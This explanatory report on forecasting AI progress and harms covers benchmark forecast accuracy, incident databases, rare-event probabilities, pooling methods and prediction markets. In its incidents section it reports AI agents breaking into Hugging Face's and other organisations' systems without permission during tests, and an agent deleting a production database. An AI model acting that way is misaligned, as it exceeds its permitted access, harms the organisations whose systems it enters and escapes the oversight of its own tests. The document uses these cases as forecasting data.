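The XPT also compares experts with superforecasters on the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled, a count that presumably treats each date in a question as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. One involves QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the last is an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025.

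| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely related the four results are. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If one underlying advance was bound to produce all four, the chances could be as high as 8.6% and 2.3%, and the results would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

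The experts' lead disappeared when all 38 questions were counted. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts' larger errors on climate questions help to explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

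So the experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also notes that the AI experts generally gave somewhat earlier dates for AI capabilities than other participants. Their AI forecasts may have been better because they knew the field, or simply because they work in it and are optimistic about it, and four related results aren't enough to tell which.

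The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile among participants.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extrapolating the trend. The median pool probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark, where the record rose from 7% to 50% during the tournament. The overall result therefore doesn't show how the pool compares with trend extrapolation on AI questions alone.

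### The AI Digest survey

Two and a half years after the XPT began, the AI Digest's crowd predicted benchmark scores much more accurately. Respondents to its survey predicted the best scores by the end of 2025 on five tests related to AI research. RE-Bench covers open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 marks a strong human solution. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, Cybench tests hacking, and FrontierMath tests mathematics. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

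| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 30. The largest error was on Cybench, where some forecasters who gave reasons expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might have attracted scrutiny.

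The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% too low before o3 came out and about 10% too high afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was close to the outcome. Giving more weight to the newer forecasts would have made this forecast less accurate, although it is usually good practice.

Several outcomes were also less certain than the table suggests. The starting FrontierMath score, 24% for o3, came from OpenAI, but the final score came from Epoch AI, whose own tests put o3 at about 19%. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model on five of the seven problems, so other models may have done better. The Cybench score is 32 out of 39 because Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks. OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, partway through the forecast period.

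People could also give 80% ranges, and about a third of those who answered did so.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| AI company revenue | 57.7% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |

Overall, 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence than 906 independent tests would be, because the ranges were judged against only seven outcomes, one for each question. If revenue had grown more slowly, dozens of misses would have been hits without anyone forecasting differently. The OSWorld share may also be out of date, since Epoch AI raised that outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

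The largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the question. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8 times, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple as usual.

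Misreading annualized revenue as the year's total was probably a minor problem. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the total. Unlike with revenue, the crowd guessed too high on public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Its forecasts of OpenAI's safety risk grades were mixed.

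### Why the benchmark record improved

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark forecasts than the others did, though the difference could easily be chance. This is some evidence against the explanation that the forecasts were accurate because the AI Digest attracted people who expected rapid progress. But both groups mostly came through the same newsletter and X posts, so the comparison can't show how a crowd of generalists would have done.

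The survey also had a horizon of only one year, compared with about two years for the XPT's benchmark questions. A short horizon alone does not make forecasts accurate. Hypermind's forecasters were predicting less than a year ahead in 2021 and still missed the MATH result by almost 38 points. Prieto also found that scores in the Metaculus tournament did not fall as the horizon lengthened.

The type of question clearly matters, because the same people over the same year were nearly right on FrontierMath and wrong by a factor of almost two on revenue. Unlike revenue, benchmarks have a fixed maximum. They also have a published history of scores, whereas forecasters had a poor starting figure for revenue.

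Experience probably helped too. By December 2024, anyone who followed AI had seen benchmark records beat expectations for three years. At least one XPT participant had already cited the Hypermind result as a warning not to underestimate progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year of Steinhardt's forecasts, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

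Experience and the choice of questions therefore explain the improvement better than the short horizon does. But there may also have been fewer surprises in 2025 than in 2022, and five related benchmarks from one year aren't enough evidence to rule that out.

### LEAP and the forecasts for 2026

LEAP's newer forecasts look too low again, though most of its questions are still open. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the 2026 question must therefore settle at 33% or more.

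The forecast did miss, but the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader noted that the previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. If ten equally good models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is 83%. People who forecast a record therefore need to account for the number of attempts as well as the skill of the models.

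In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The highest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

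That result passed the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached those of the superforecasters and experts. The question is about the longest horizon, so later models can only raise the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

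The AI Digest's 2026 survey can't be scored until the year ends, but individual forecasts show that errors can change direction from one year to the next. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, had been too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. For the end of 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that this forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

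### Bias, overconfidence and what pooling can repair

Narrow ranges are the easier fault to fix, because averaging people's probability curves widens the range when the forecasters disagree. This would have helped with a question like COCO, as long as some forecasters expected a new record. But no method of averaging can widen the range enough if everybody is confident in the same wrong number.

A bias shared across the crowd is harder to correct. For the Mathematical Olympiad, the forecasts of 8.6% and 2.3% have a mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of 4.5%. Extremizing the second figure with a power of 1.5 would have lowered it to 1%. A crowd with more people who expected fast progress would have done better, but an organiser in 2022 had no settled record showing that those people were right.

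The AI Digest results show that shifting forecasts to correct past errors may achieve little. On the four percentage scores, the median forecast was 6.6 points too low on average. Adding 6.6 points to all four forecasts, which requires knowing the outcomes, would have reduced the average miss only from 10.1 points to 9.8. It would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench and FrontierMath.

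An organiser could instead add a trend forecast to the pool. If the crowd and the trend line are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two forecasts reduces squared error by 25%. Up-to-date starting figures would also help, as the revenue question showed. So would asking everyone to reconsider their forecasts after a release as important as o3.

Any further correction needs a longer record. Nobody can yet measure the calibration of AGI forecasts, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six months to two years away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Organisers should spread the tournament questions over several years and include subjects other than benchmarks.

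## Forecasting AI incidents and other rare harms

Organisers usually have to settle questions about AI incidents from news reports or from databases built on them, because nobody has a complete list of incidents and the people who first learn that an AI system has caused harm often have reasons to keep quiet. Benchmark questions are settled by published scores, which companies are keen to release when they are good.

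### What counts as an incident

Two public collections supply most of the counts. Human editors run one of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, but they don't rule on whether the allegation is true. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and stops.

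The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident must involve actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to such harm.

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
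|---|---|---|
| One entry is | an event, with all reports of it attached | a group of news stories |
| Who classifies it | human editors | language models |
| Harm needed | alleged harm or near harm | actual harm, or plausible future harm |
| Date of the entry | when the event happened, if known | usually close to the news coverage |

The "hazard" label in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is broad enough to include the unveiling of a cruise missile, a funding round for drone software and a central banker's warning about jobs. AIID editors would normally leave all of these out because no specific harm has occurred.

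The totals therefore differ widely. AIID editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, a pace of about 440 a year. The OECD gives two figures for its monitor, about 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year. A forecaster asked for "the number of AI incidents next year" could be wrong by a factor of 25 just by having the wrong collection in mind.

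Duplicates add to the difference. The OECD attaches articles to an event for four days and warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. On one day the monitor carried two overlapping entries about smart glasses and suspected cheating in South Korean exams. AIID editors add a later lawsuit or investigation to the existing record, but they also have to decide where an event ends and may record both a campaign and a single attack within it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, found that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous and that some uncertainty in the reports is unavoidable.

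### Attention, gaps and delays

News-based incident counts rise when the press writes more about AI. If the number of AI stories doubles and incidents stay at the same share of them, the count doubles even if AI systems do no more harm. This seems to be roughly what has happened. An OECD talk at a 2026 conference reported a rising count but a stable share of all AI events, and according to the monitor's front page, the share has fallen. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so a trend line across that date may be misleading.

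Many incidents never reach either collection, and others are added late. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many of the 109 new records describe older events. He had searched news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for cases that editors had missed, and found some in Croatia from 2023 and 2024. The count for 2024 was still growing in 2026, partly because of where one editor chose to look. A forecasting question about the number of incidents therefore needs a fixed date on which the organiser takes the count.

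Companies can also take time to discover or disclose an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems without permission, as PBS, the American public broadcaster, reported. The Hugging Face intrusion shows how many dates one event can have:

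- The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).
- Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that they were its own. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack.
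- OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) puts the event on 22 July.

A question with a deadline of 15 July could settle as yes or no depending on which date the organiser uses. Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Without that review, the cases might never have been counted.

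### From a rate to a probability

Forecasts of rare harm often start from a rate, such as one event every 20 years. If the rate is constant and one event doesn't make another more likely, the probability of at least one event is

1 − exp(−rate × years).

This follows from dividing the period into n short intervals, each with a rate × years / n chance of an event. The chance that no interval contains an event is (1 − rate × years / n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rate × years) as n grows.

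| Events per year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 92% | 99% |

For small risks, the probability is almost exactly the rate times the number of years. The formula also works with other measures of exposure, such as test runs. Three intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, and at that rate the chance of at least one more in another 141,006 runs is 95%.

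AI incidents may not occur at a constant rate or independently of one another. If the rate starts at 0.05 a year and doubles every year, the expected number of events over five years is 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), or 1.55, and the probability of at least one is 79%, compared with 22% if the rate stays constant. Clustering lowers the probability for a given average rate. If incidents average 0.4 a year but come in groups of four, because one badly configured system causes all four, there are only 0.1 groups a year. The chance of any incident in a year is then 9.5%, compared with 33% if incidents are independent.

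Five years without a particular kind of harm does not show that the harm is rare. Its rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of no cases in five years.

When forecasters disagree about the rate of an event, the organiser should convert each rate to a probability before pooling them. Suppose one person expects 0.01 events a year and another expects one. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 9.5% probability of at least one event and the second gives almost 100%, so someone who trusts both forecasters equally should say about 55%. Averaging the rates first would instead give 0.505 events a year and a probability of 99.4%.

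### Events and reports of events

An organiser can ask whether something will happen or whether anyone will report that it happened. Suppose a share d of events becomes public before the deadline, and false reports appear at a rate f. The probability that a question about reports settles as yes is then

1 − exp(−(rate × d + f) × years).

If events happen at an average rate of 0.5 a year, each has a 40% chance of becoming public before the deadline, and there are no false reports, then the probability that at least one is reported within a one-year deadline is 18%. The probability that at least one happens in that year is 39%. In practice, organisers settle both kinds of question from public information, but a question about whether an event happened can still settle as yes if the news comes out after the deadline.

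Settlement rules can narrow a question much further. RAND asked a crowd about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure before 1 July 2026. To count, an attack had to meet several conditions, including substantial use of AI during the attack. It also had to occur in one of 19 named countries, so an attack in Poland or Spain would not have settled the question as yes. Strict conditions make disputes less likely, but a low forecast may then reflect the conditions as much as the danger.

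### Crowd questions before the summer of 2026

Crowds had been forecasting this kind of event for several years. The earliest questions required severe harm to resolve as yes. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, the Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved as no.

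Metaculus (2023) also asked when someone would first report that an AI agent had been used to do significant harm. The 43 forecasters gave a median of May 2024 and a 75th percentile of January 2025. The question was still unresolved in June 2025. Either the crowd expected such harm too early, or "significant" was too vague to resolve the question.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was closer to what later happened. It covered the last three weeks of 2024. Its 29 forecasters gave it a 5% chance, and it resolved as no. A version with a 2033 deadline stood at 95% on Metaculus in October 2024 and again the following June. Assuming a constant rate, 95% implies about 0.36 events a year, or a 2% chance in three weeks, so the crowd's 5% was rather high by comparison. The reports of July 2026 appear to meet the wording of the 2033 question.

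Forecasts on the question most directly about the event did worse. In July 2025, 14 people answering Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) gave a median date of July 2028. By November, with 16 forecasters, the median had moved later, to November 2028, and the 25th percentile was April 2027. If the July 2026 intrusions count, the event came at least nine months before that 25th percentile. If the risk was constant up to April 2027, the November forecast implied only about a 13% chance of an intrusion by mid-July 2026. The rate implied by the 95% forecast gives 21% for the same eight months.

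Sixteen people is a small crowd, and some of their forecasts may have been old. The question stays open until the end of 2049, and Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime, so a forecast can stay in the pool for almost two and a half years. None of these questions was about the probability of an intrusion by summer 2026, and none mentioned agents escaping from a company's own tests. The forecasts also don't show a bias in one direction, since the crowd apparently expected harm from agents too early and unauthorized access too late.

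After the Hugging Face intrusion, Metaculus opened a question on whether anyone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken any OpenAI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. Someone who thinks there is a 14% chance that the agents took weights, and a 50% chance that anyone would confirm it in time if they did, would give the same answer.

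### Pooling small probabilities

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 3.7%, while the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.0%. If the event would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $37 million with the mean and about $10 million with the geometric mean of odds.

The geometric mean's sensitivity to low answers is a bigger problem for rare events. If the lowest answer changes from 0.1% to one in a million, the pooled forecast falls from 1.0% to 0.1%, even though nobody has a forecasting record that could distinguish those two answers.

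The choice again depends on why people disagree. If two of the three have misjudged the same evidence, one ten times too low and the other ten times too high, 1.0% is the better answer. If all three hold rival theories of how the harm could happen, and the theories are equally likely, 3.7% is better, and a planner who used 1.0% would spend too little on prevention.

The geometric mean with a minimum allowed probability is still a reasonable default for the forecast, but for a rare and severe harm the organiser should publish the arithmetic mean next to it. If the arithmetic mean is much larger than the geometric mean, it depends heavily on one or two people, whose reasons are worth reading.

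### Asking for small probabilities

The pooling formula can only use the numbers people enter, and for small risks those numbers are easily distorted. A forecaster who thinks a risk is 0.3% must enter 0% or 1% if the site accepts only whole percentages. A site with a minimum of 0.1% records one in a thousand for someone who means one in a million. Rounding in the display can matter too. Metaculus's page for the infrastructure question shows the forecast as 0.5% in one place and 1% in another. The difference has no practical effect on a Brier score, but it doubles an expected loss calculated from the forecast.

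Odds scales and comparisons with known risks avoid rounding, but they can change the answers enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, people who used odds and saw examples of rare events gave a median extinction risk 750,000 times lower than people who answered in percentages. Because the same group got both the odds format and the examples, it is unclear how much each contributed, and the comparison doesn't show which answer was better. Examples of only very rare events may lower people's estimates, so a list that runs from common risks to extremely rare ones seems safer, though that also needs testing.

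An easier check is to convert the answer to another period and ask whether the forecaster still believes it. A risk of 0.3% a year is about 26% over a century if the rate stays constant. A forecaster who accepts the first figure but rejects the second either expects the rate to fall or hasn't thought carefully about one of them.

### OpenAI's risk grades

The AI Digest's 2025 survey avoided tiny probabilities by asking about warning signs instead of harm. It asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. Epoch AI reports the results.

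| Area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |

On the three questions that settled, the crowd's median forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.26 and a log score of −0.72. That is very slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, which would have scored 0.25 and −0.69. Three questions are too few to show much about the crowd's accuracy. Its forecasts implied a 12% chance that all three grades would rise if the questions were independent, and a higher chance if grades tend to rise together.

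The 30% forecast is the clear miss, and the forecasters' written reasons help explain it. A model could earn OpenAI's "high" grade either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to produce anything truly new. Epoch AI thinks that they were right about this but underestimated the help to non-experts, and that GPT-5.2 earned the grade that way. If each condition has a 30% chance of being met and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is met is 51%, so a forecaster who focuses on only one will give much too low a probability.

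Some forecasters also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks. Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI had the same incentive when it assigned the grades that the crowd forecast well. A higher grade is a company's judgement about what its model could do, so a crowd that forecasts grades well may not forecast attacks well.

### The study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect such warning signs to the harm itself in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

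| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The generalists' answers were similar. At a constant rate, a 0.3% chance per year becomes 3% over ten years, and a 1.5% chance becomes 14%, so the assumption about the test greatly affects the ten-year forecast.

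Most participants expected AI to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it in April 2025. The institute thinks models had probably also met another of the 13 assumptions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The panel's error about the date also affects its baseline. For any one person,

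baseline = q × (risk if AI passes) + (1 − q) × (risk if it doesn't),

where q is the chance that AI passes by the date in the question, the first quarter of 2026. Someone who answers 0.3% and 1.5% can't consistently put q above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% already makes 0.3%. Once AI had passed, the 0.3% was out of date by that person's own reasoning.

This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. People gave that figure for a result they thought unlikely, and they may see the test as weaker evidence once a model has passed it and no epidemic has followed. A later study supports some caution. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills, and the institute collected forecasts of the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports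 that superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028.

The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together. But they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some of the agreement may come from herding. They said the chance of an outbreak would only double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful. An epidemic requires much more than laboratory skill, so a trial can settle only part of the disagreement about harm, even if its result was forecast well.

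### Why forecasts near 1% are so hard to check

Suppose a crowd gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If the crowd is perfectly calibrated, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If the true risk is twice as high, that chance is 13%. Seeing no events, or only one, is therefore weak evidence about whether the crowd's forecasts are too low.

If a calibrated crowd gives each of 300 events a 1% chance, about three should happen. An organiser might call the forecasts too low if seven or more happen. A calibrated crowd would fail this test by chance about 3% of the time, but if the true risk were 3%, the crowd would fail about 80% of the time. Detecting a true risk of 2% as reliably takes about 900 questions. Forecasts that are too high are even harder to detect, because a calibrated crowd would see no events in 300 questions about 5% of the time.

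How long it would take to choose between pooling rules also depends on those numbers. If the three people in the earlier example gave the same answers to 300 questions, the mean would predict about 11 events and the geometric mean of odds about three. Nobody has close to 300 settled AI questions in this range, and nobody ever will for forecasts like the XPT's extinction medians of 0.38% and 3%.

Calibration is harder to assess when outcomes are related. One dangerous model could cause several of the events within a month, and a good safeguard could prevent most of them. Even if the correlation between any two events is just 0.01, 300 questions provide only as much information about calibration as 75 unrelated ones.

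Organisers can get a usable track record sooner by asking about smaller and more frequent incidents. Of the AIID's 109 new records, Atherton classed seven as failures of AI agents and workflow software, such as an agent deleting a company's production database. If the average is seven a quarter and the incidents are unrelated, the chance of ten or more in the next quarter is 17%. Questions about such counts settle within months, and an organiser could ask dozens of them a year across different kinds of harm. However, forecasters would have to predict how the editors search for cases as well as how often incidents happen. A crowd that is well calibrated on these incidents may also be badly wrong about rarer harms such as epidemics.

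## How pooled forecasts compare with prediction markets

In a prediction market, the weight of each trader's belief depends on the money behind it. Suppose one trader has $3,000 and gives an event a 60% chance, while another has $1,000 and gives it 20%. If both stake the amount that makes their money grow fastest in the long run, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money:

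(3,000 × 60% + 1,000 × 20%) / 4,000 = 50%.

If the event happens, each trader's money is multiplied by the probability they gave it, divided by the market price. The second trader then has $400 and the first has $3,600, so the first trader's weight in the next market rises from 75% to 90%. A market therefore automatically weights people by past accuracy, though traders can also buy influence with money they earned elsewhere. Prices also respond quickly to news, because the first person to trade on it makes the most profit.

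### Random assignment

People who choose to trade may know more than people who answer polls, so a simple comparison of the two can mislead. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to markets or polls that covered 261 events over two seasons. Market participants traded with one another and competed on earnings. Poll participants competed on Brier scores, alone or in teams of up to 15, according to Penn Almanac.

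*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that the market was more accurate than the plain mean of the polls but less accurate than the weighted and recalibrated team polls. Unlike the traders, the teams could discuss the questions, so weighting and recalibration may not explain all of their advantage over the market.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) removed that difference in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by collecting prices and stated beliefs from the same people. In the tournament's third year, 535 randomly assigned traders had to state their probability for an event each time they placed an order. The researchers pooled these beliefs for 113 yes-or-no questions, using settings chosen from the previous year's data. They used Brier scores that run from 0 to 2, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

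| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Newest 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Mean of the price and the final pool of beliefs | 0.210 |

The pooled beliefs scored better than the market price, but the difference could be luck (p = 0.15). There is much stronger evidence that the average of the two beat the price (p = 0.004), which it did on 85% of the questions. We calculate from the scores that the price and the pooled beliefs typically differed by about 13 percentage points, which is why averaging them helped.

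The traders saw the latest price and other people's offers before stating their beliefs, so a poll run without a market might do worse. But nobody earned money for accurate trades or accurate stated beliefs. People who placed orders on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card.

The beliefs were more accurate than the price in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.232 against 0.271, and slightly less accurate in the second half, at 0.191 against 0.185. Dana and colleagues also related the gap to the time left and to the bid-ask spread, the difference between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Their estimates imply that with no spread, beliefs were more accurate than the price when a question had more than about three months left. With a spread of 10 points, beliefs were more accurate when more than about a month and a half was left.

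It is still unclear why the pooled beliefs had an early advantage. Traders may not have wanted to tie up their play money for months, but that should mainly harm calibration, and the advantage came mostly from better discrimination. Some informed traders may also have found nobody to trade with, so their orders never affected the price. However, adding the beliefs attached to those orders did not improve the pool.

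### Better forecasters and better markets

*Crowd Prediction Systems* suggests that the choice of forecasters matters more than the choice between a market and a poll. In the tournament's final season, the Good Judgment Project ran both systems with ordinary forecasters and with superforecasters. The table gives Brier scores on 136 questions, again on a scale from 0 to 2.

| System | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
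|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, weighted and extremized | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The superforecasters scored about a fifth better, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. The difference between markets and polls could be due to chance. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices, with a setting that also suited the previous season's market, improved their score from 0.173 to 0.161 and removed most of the gap with the polls. The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to markets or polls, and most of those who had a choice stayed with polls. This may have slightly favoured the polls.

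This market used an automated dealer, whereas traders in the earlier tests dealt with one another. The project had compared the two designs a year before by randomly assigning people to them. On 147 questions, the market with the dealer did better, scoring 0.211 against 0.245. Most of the difference came from questions with few traders. So the polls won the earlier tests partly because that market design works badly when few people trade.

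Polls were better than markets at identifying skilled forecasters. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. A single large bet can determine a trader's earnings for a season, while one question has a limited effect on an average Brier score. But the top 2% of traders did as well in later polls as the top 2% of poll members.

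### The gap in football forecasting

Sports betting is a harder test for polls, because the markets are large and the traders have plenty of data. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared several ways to forecast the margin of victory in American football. The betting market's typical error was 13.3 points. The error was 0.1 points larger for the average forecast from an online contest, and 0.4 points larger for a simple formula based on home advantage and the two teams' recent records.

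*Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) found an equally small difference in 210 football games. On a scale where lower is better and a 50% forecast scores 0.25, two markets scored about 0.211 and the plain mean of a contest's forecasts scored 0.217. The difference was not statistically significant. An earlier study of the same contest had found a significant advantage for the markets, but it used averages that counted every missing forecast as 50%. Leaving out the missing forecasts made the poll more accurate, so a market's apparent advantage can come from poor handling of the poll's data.

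The football questions settled within days and the geopolitical ones usually within months. Many AI questions stay open for years, so these results are weak evidence of how well markets would forecast them.

### The cost of waiting

Chen and colleagues could ignore interest because their markets were short. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹, or about 70 cents, today. If you believe a contract has a 60% chance of paying a dollar in nine years, it is worth 0.60 × 70, or about 42 cents, to you today. Someone who reads that price as a probability gets 42% instead of 60%.

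The opposite contract, which pays if the event does not happen, is worth 28 cents to you. Together the two contracts are worth 70 cents, but they always pay out one dollar in total, so the exchange must collect a dollar from the two buyers. If everybody gives the event a 60% chance, no one will pay the missing 30 cents and no trade takes place. For a new pair of contracts to attract two buyers, their probabilities must differ by at least

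1.04⁹ − 1 = 42 percentage points.

The table shows how quickly this problem grows.

| Time until payment | Value of a contract with a 60% chance of paying $1 | Difference in beliefs needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59 cents | 1 point |
| 1 year | 58 cents | 4 points |
| 3 years | 53 cents | 12 points |
| 9 years | 42 cents | 42 points |

In a prediction market on a nine-year question about artificial general intelligence, someone who put the probability at 80% could trade with someone who put it at 30%, but people at 70% and 40% could not trade with each other. The price would then reflect only the views of people who strongly disagreed with each other.

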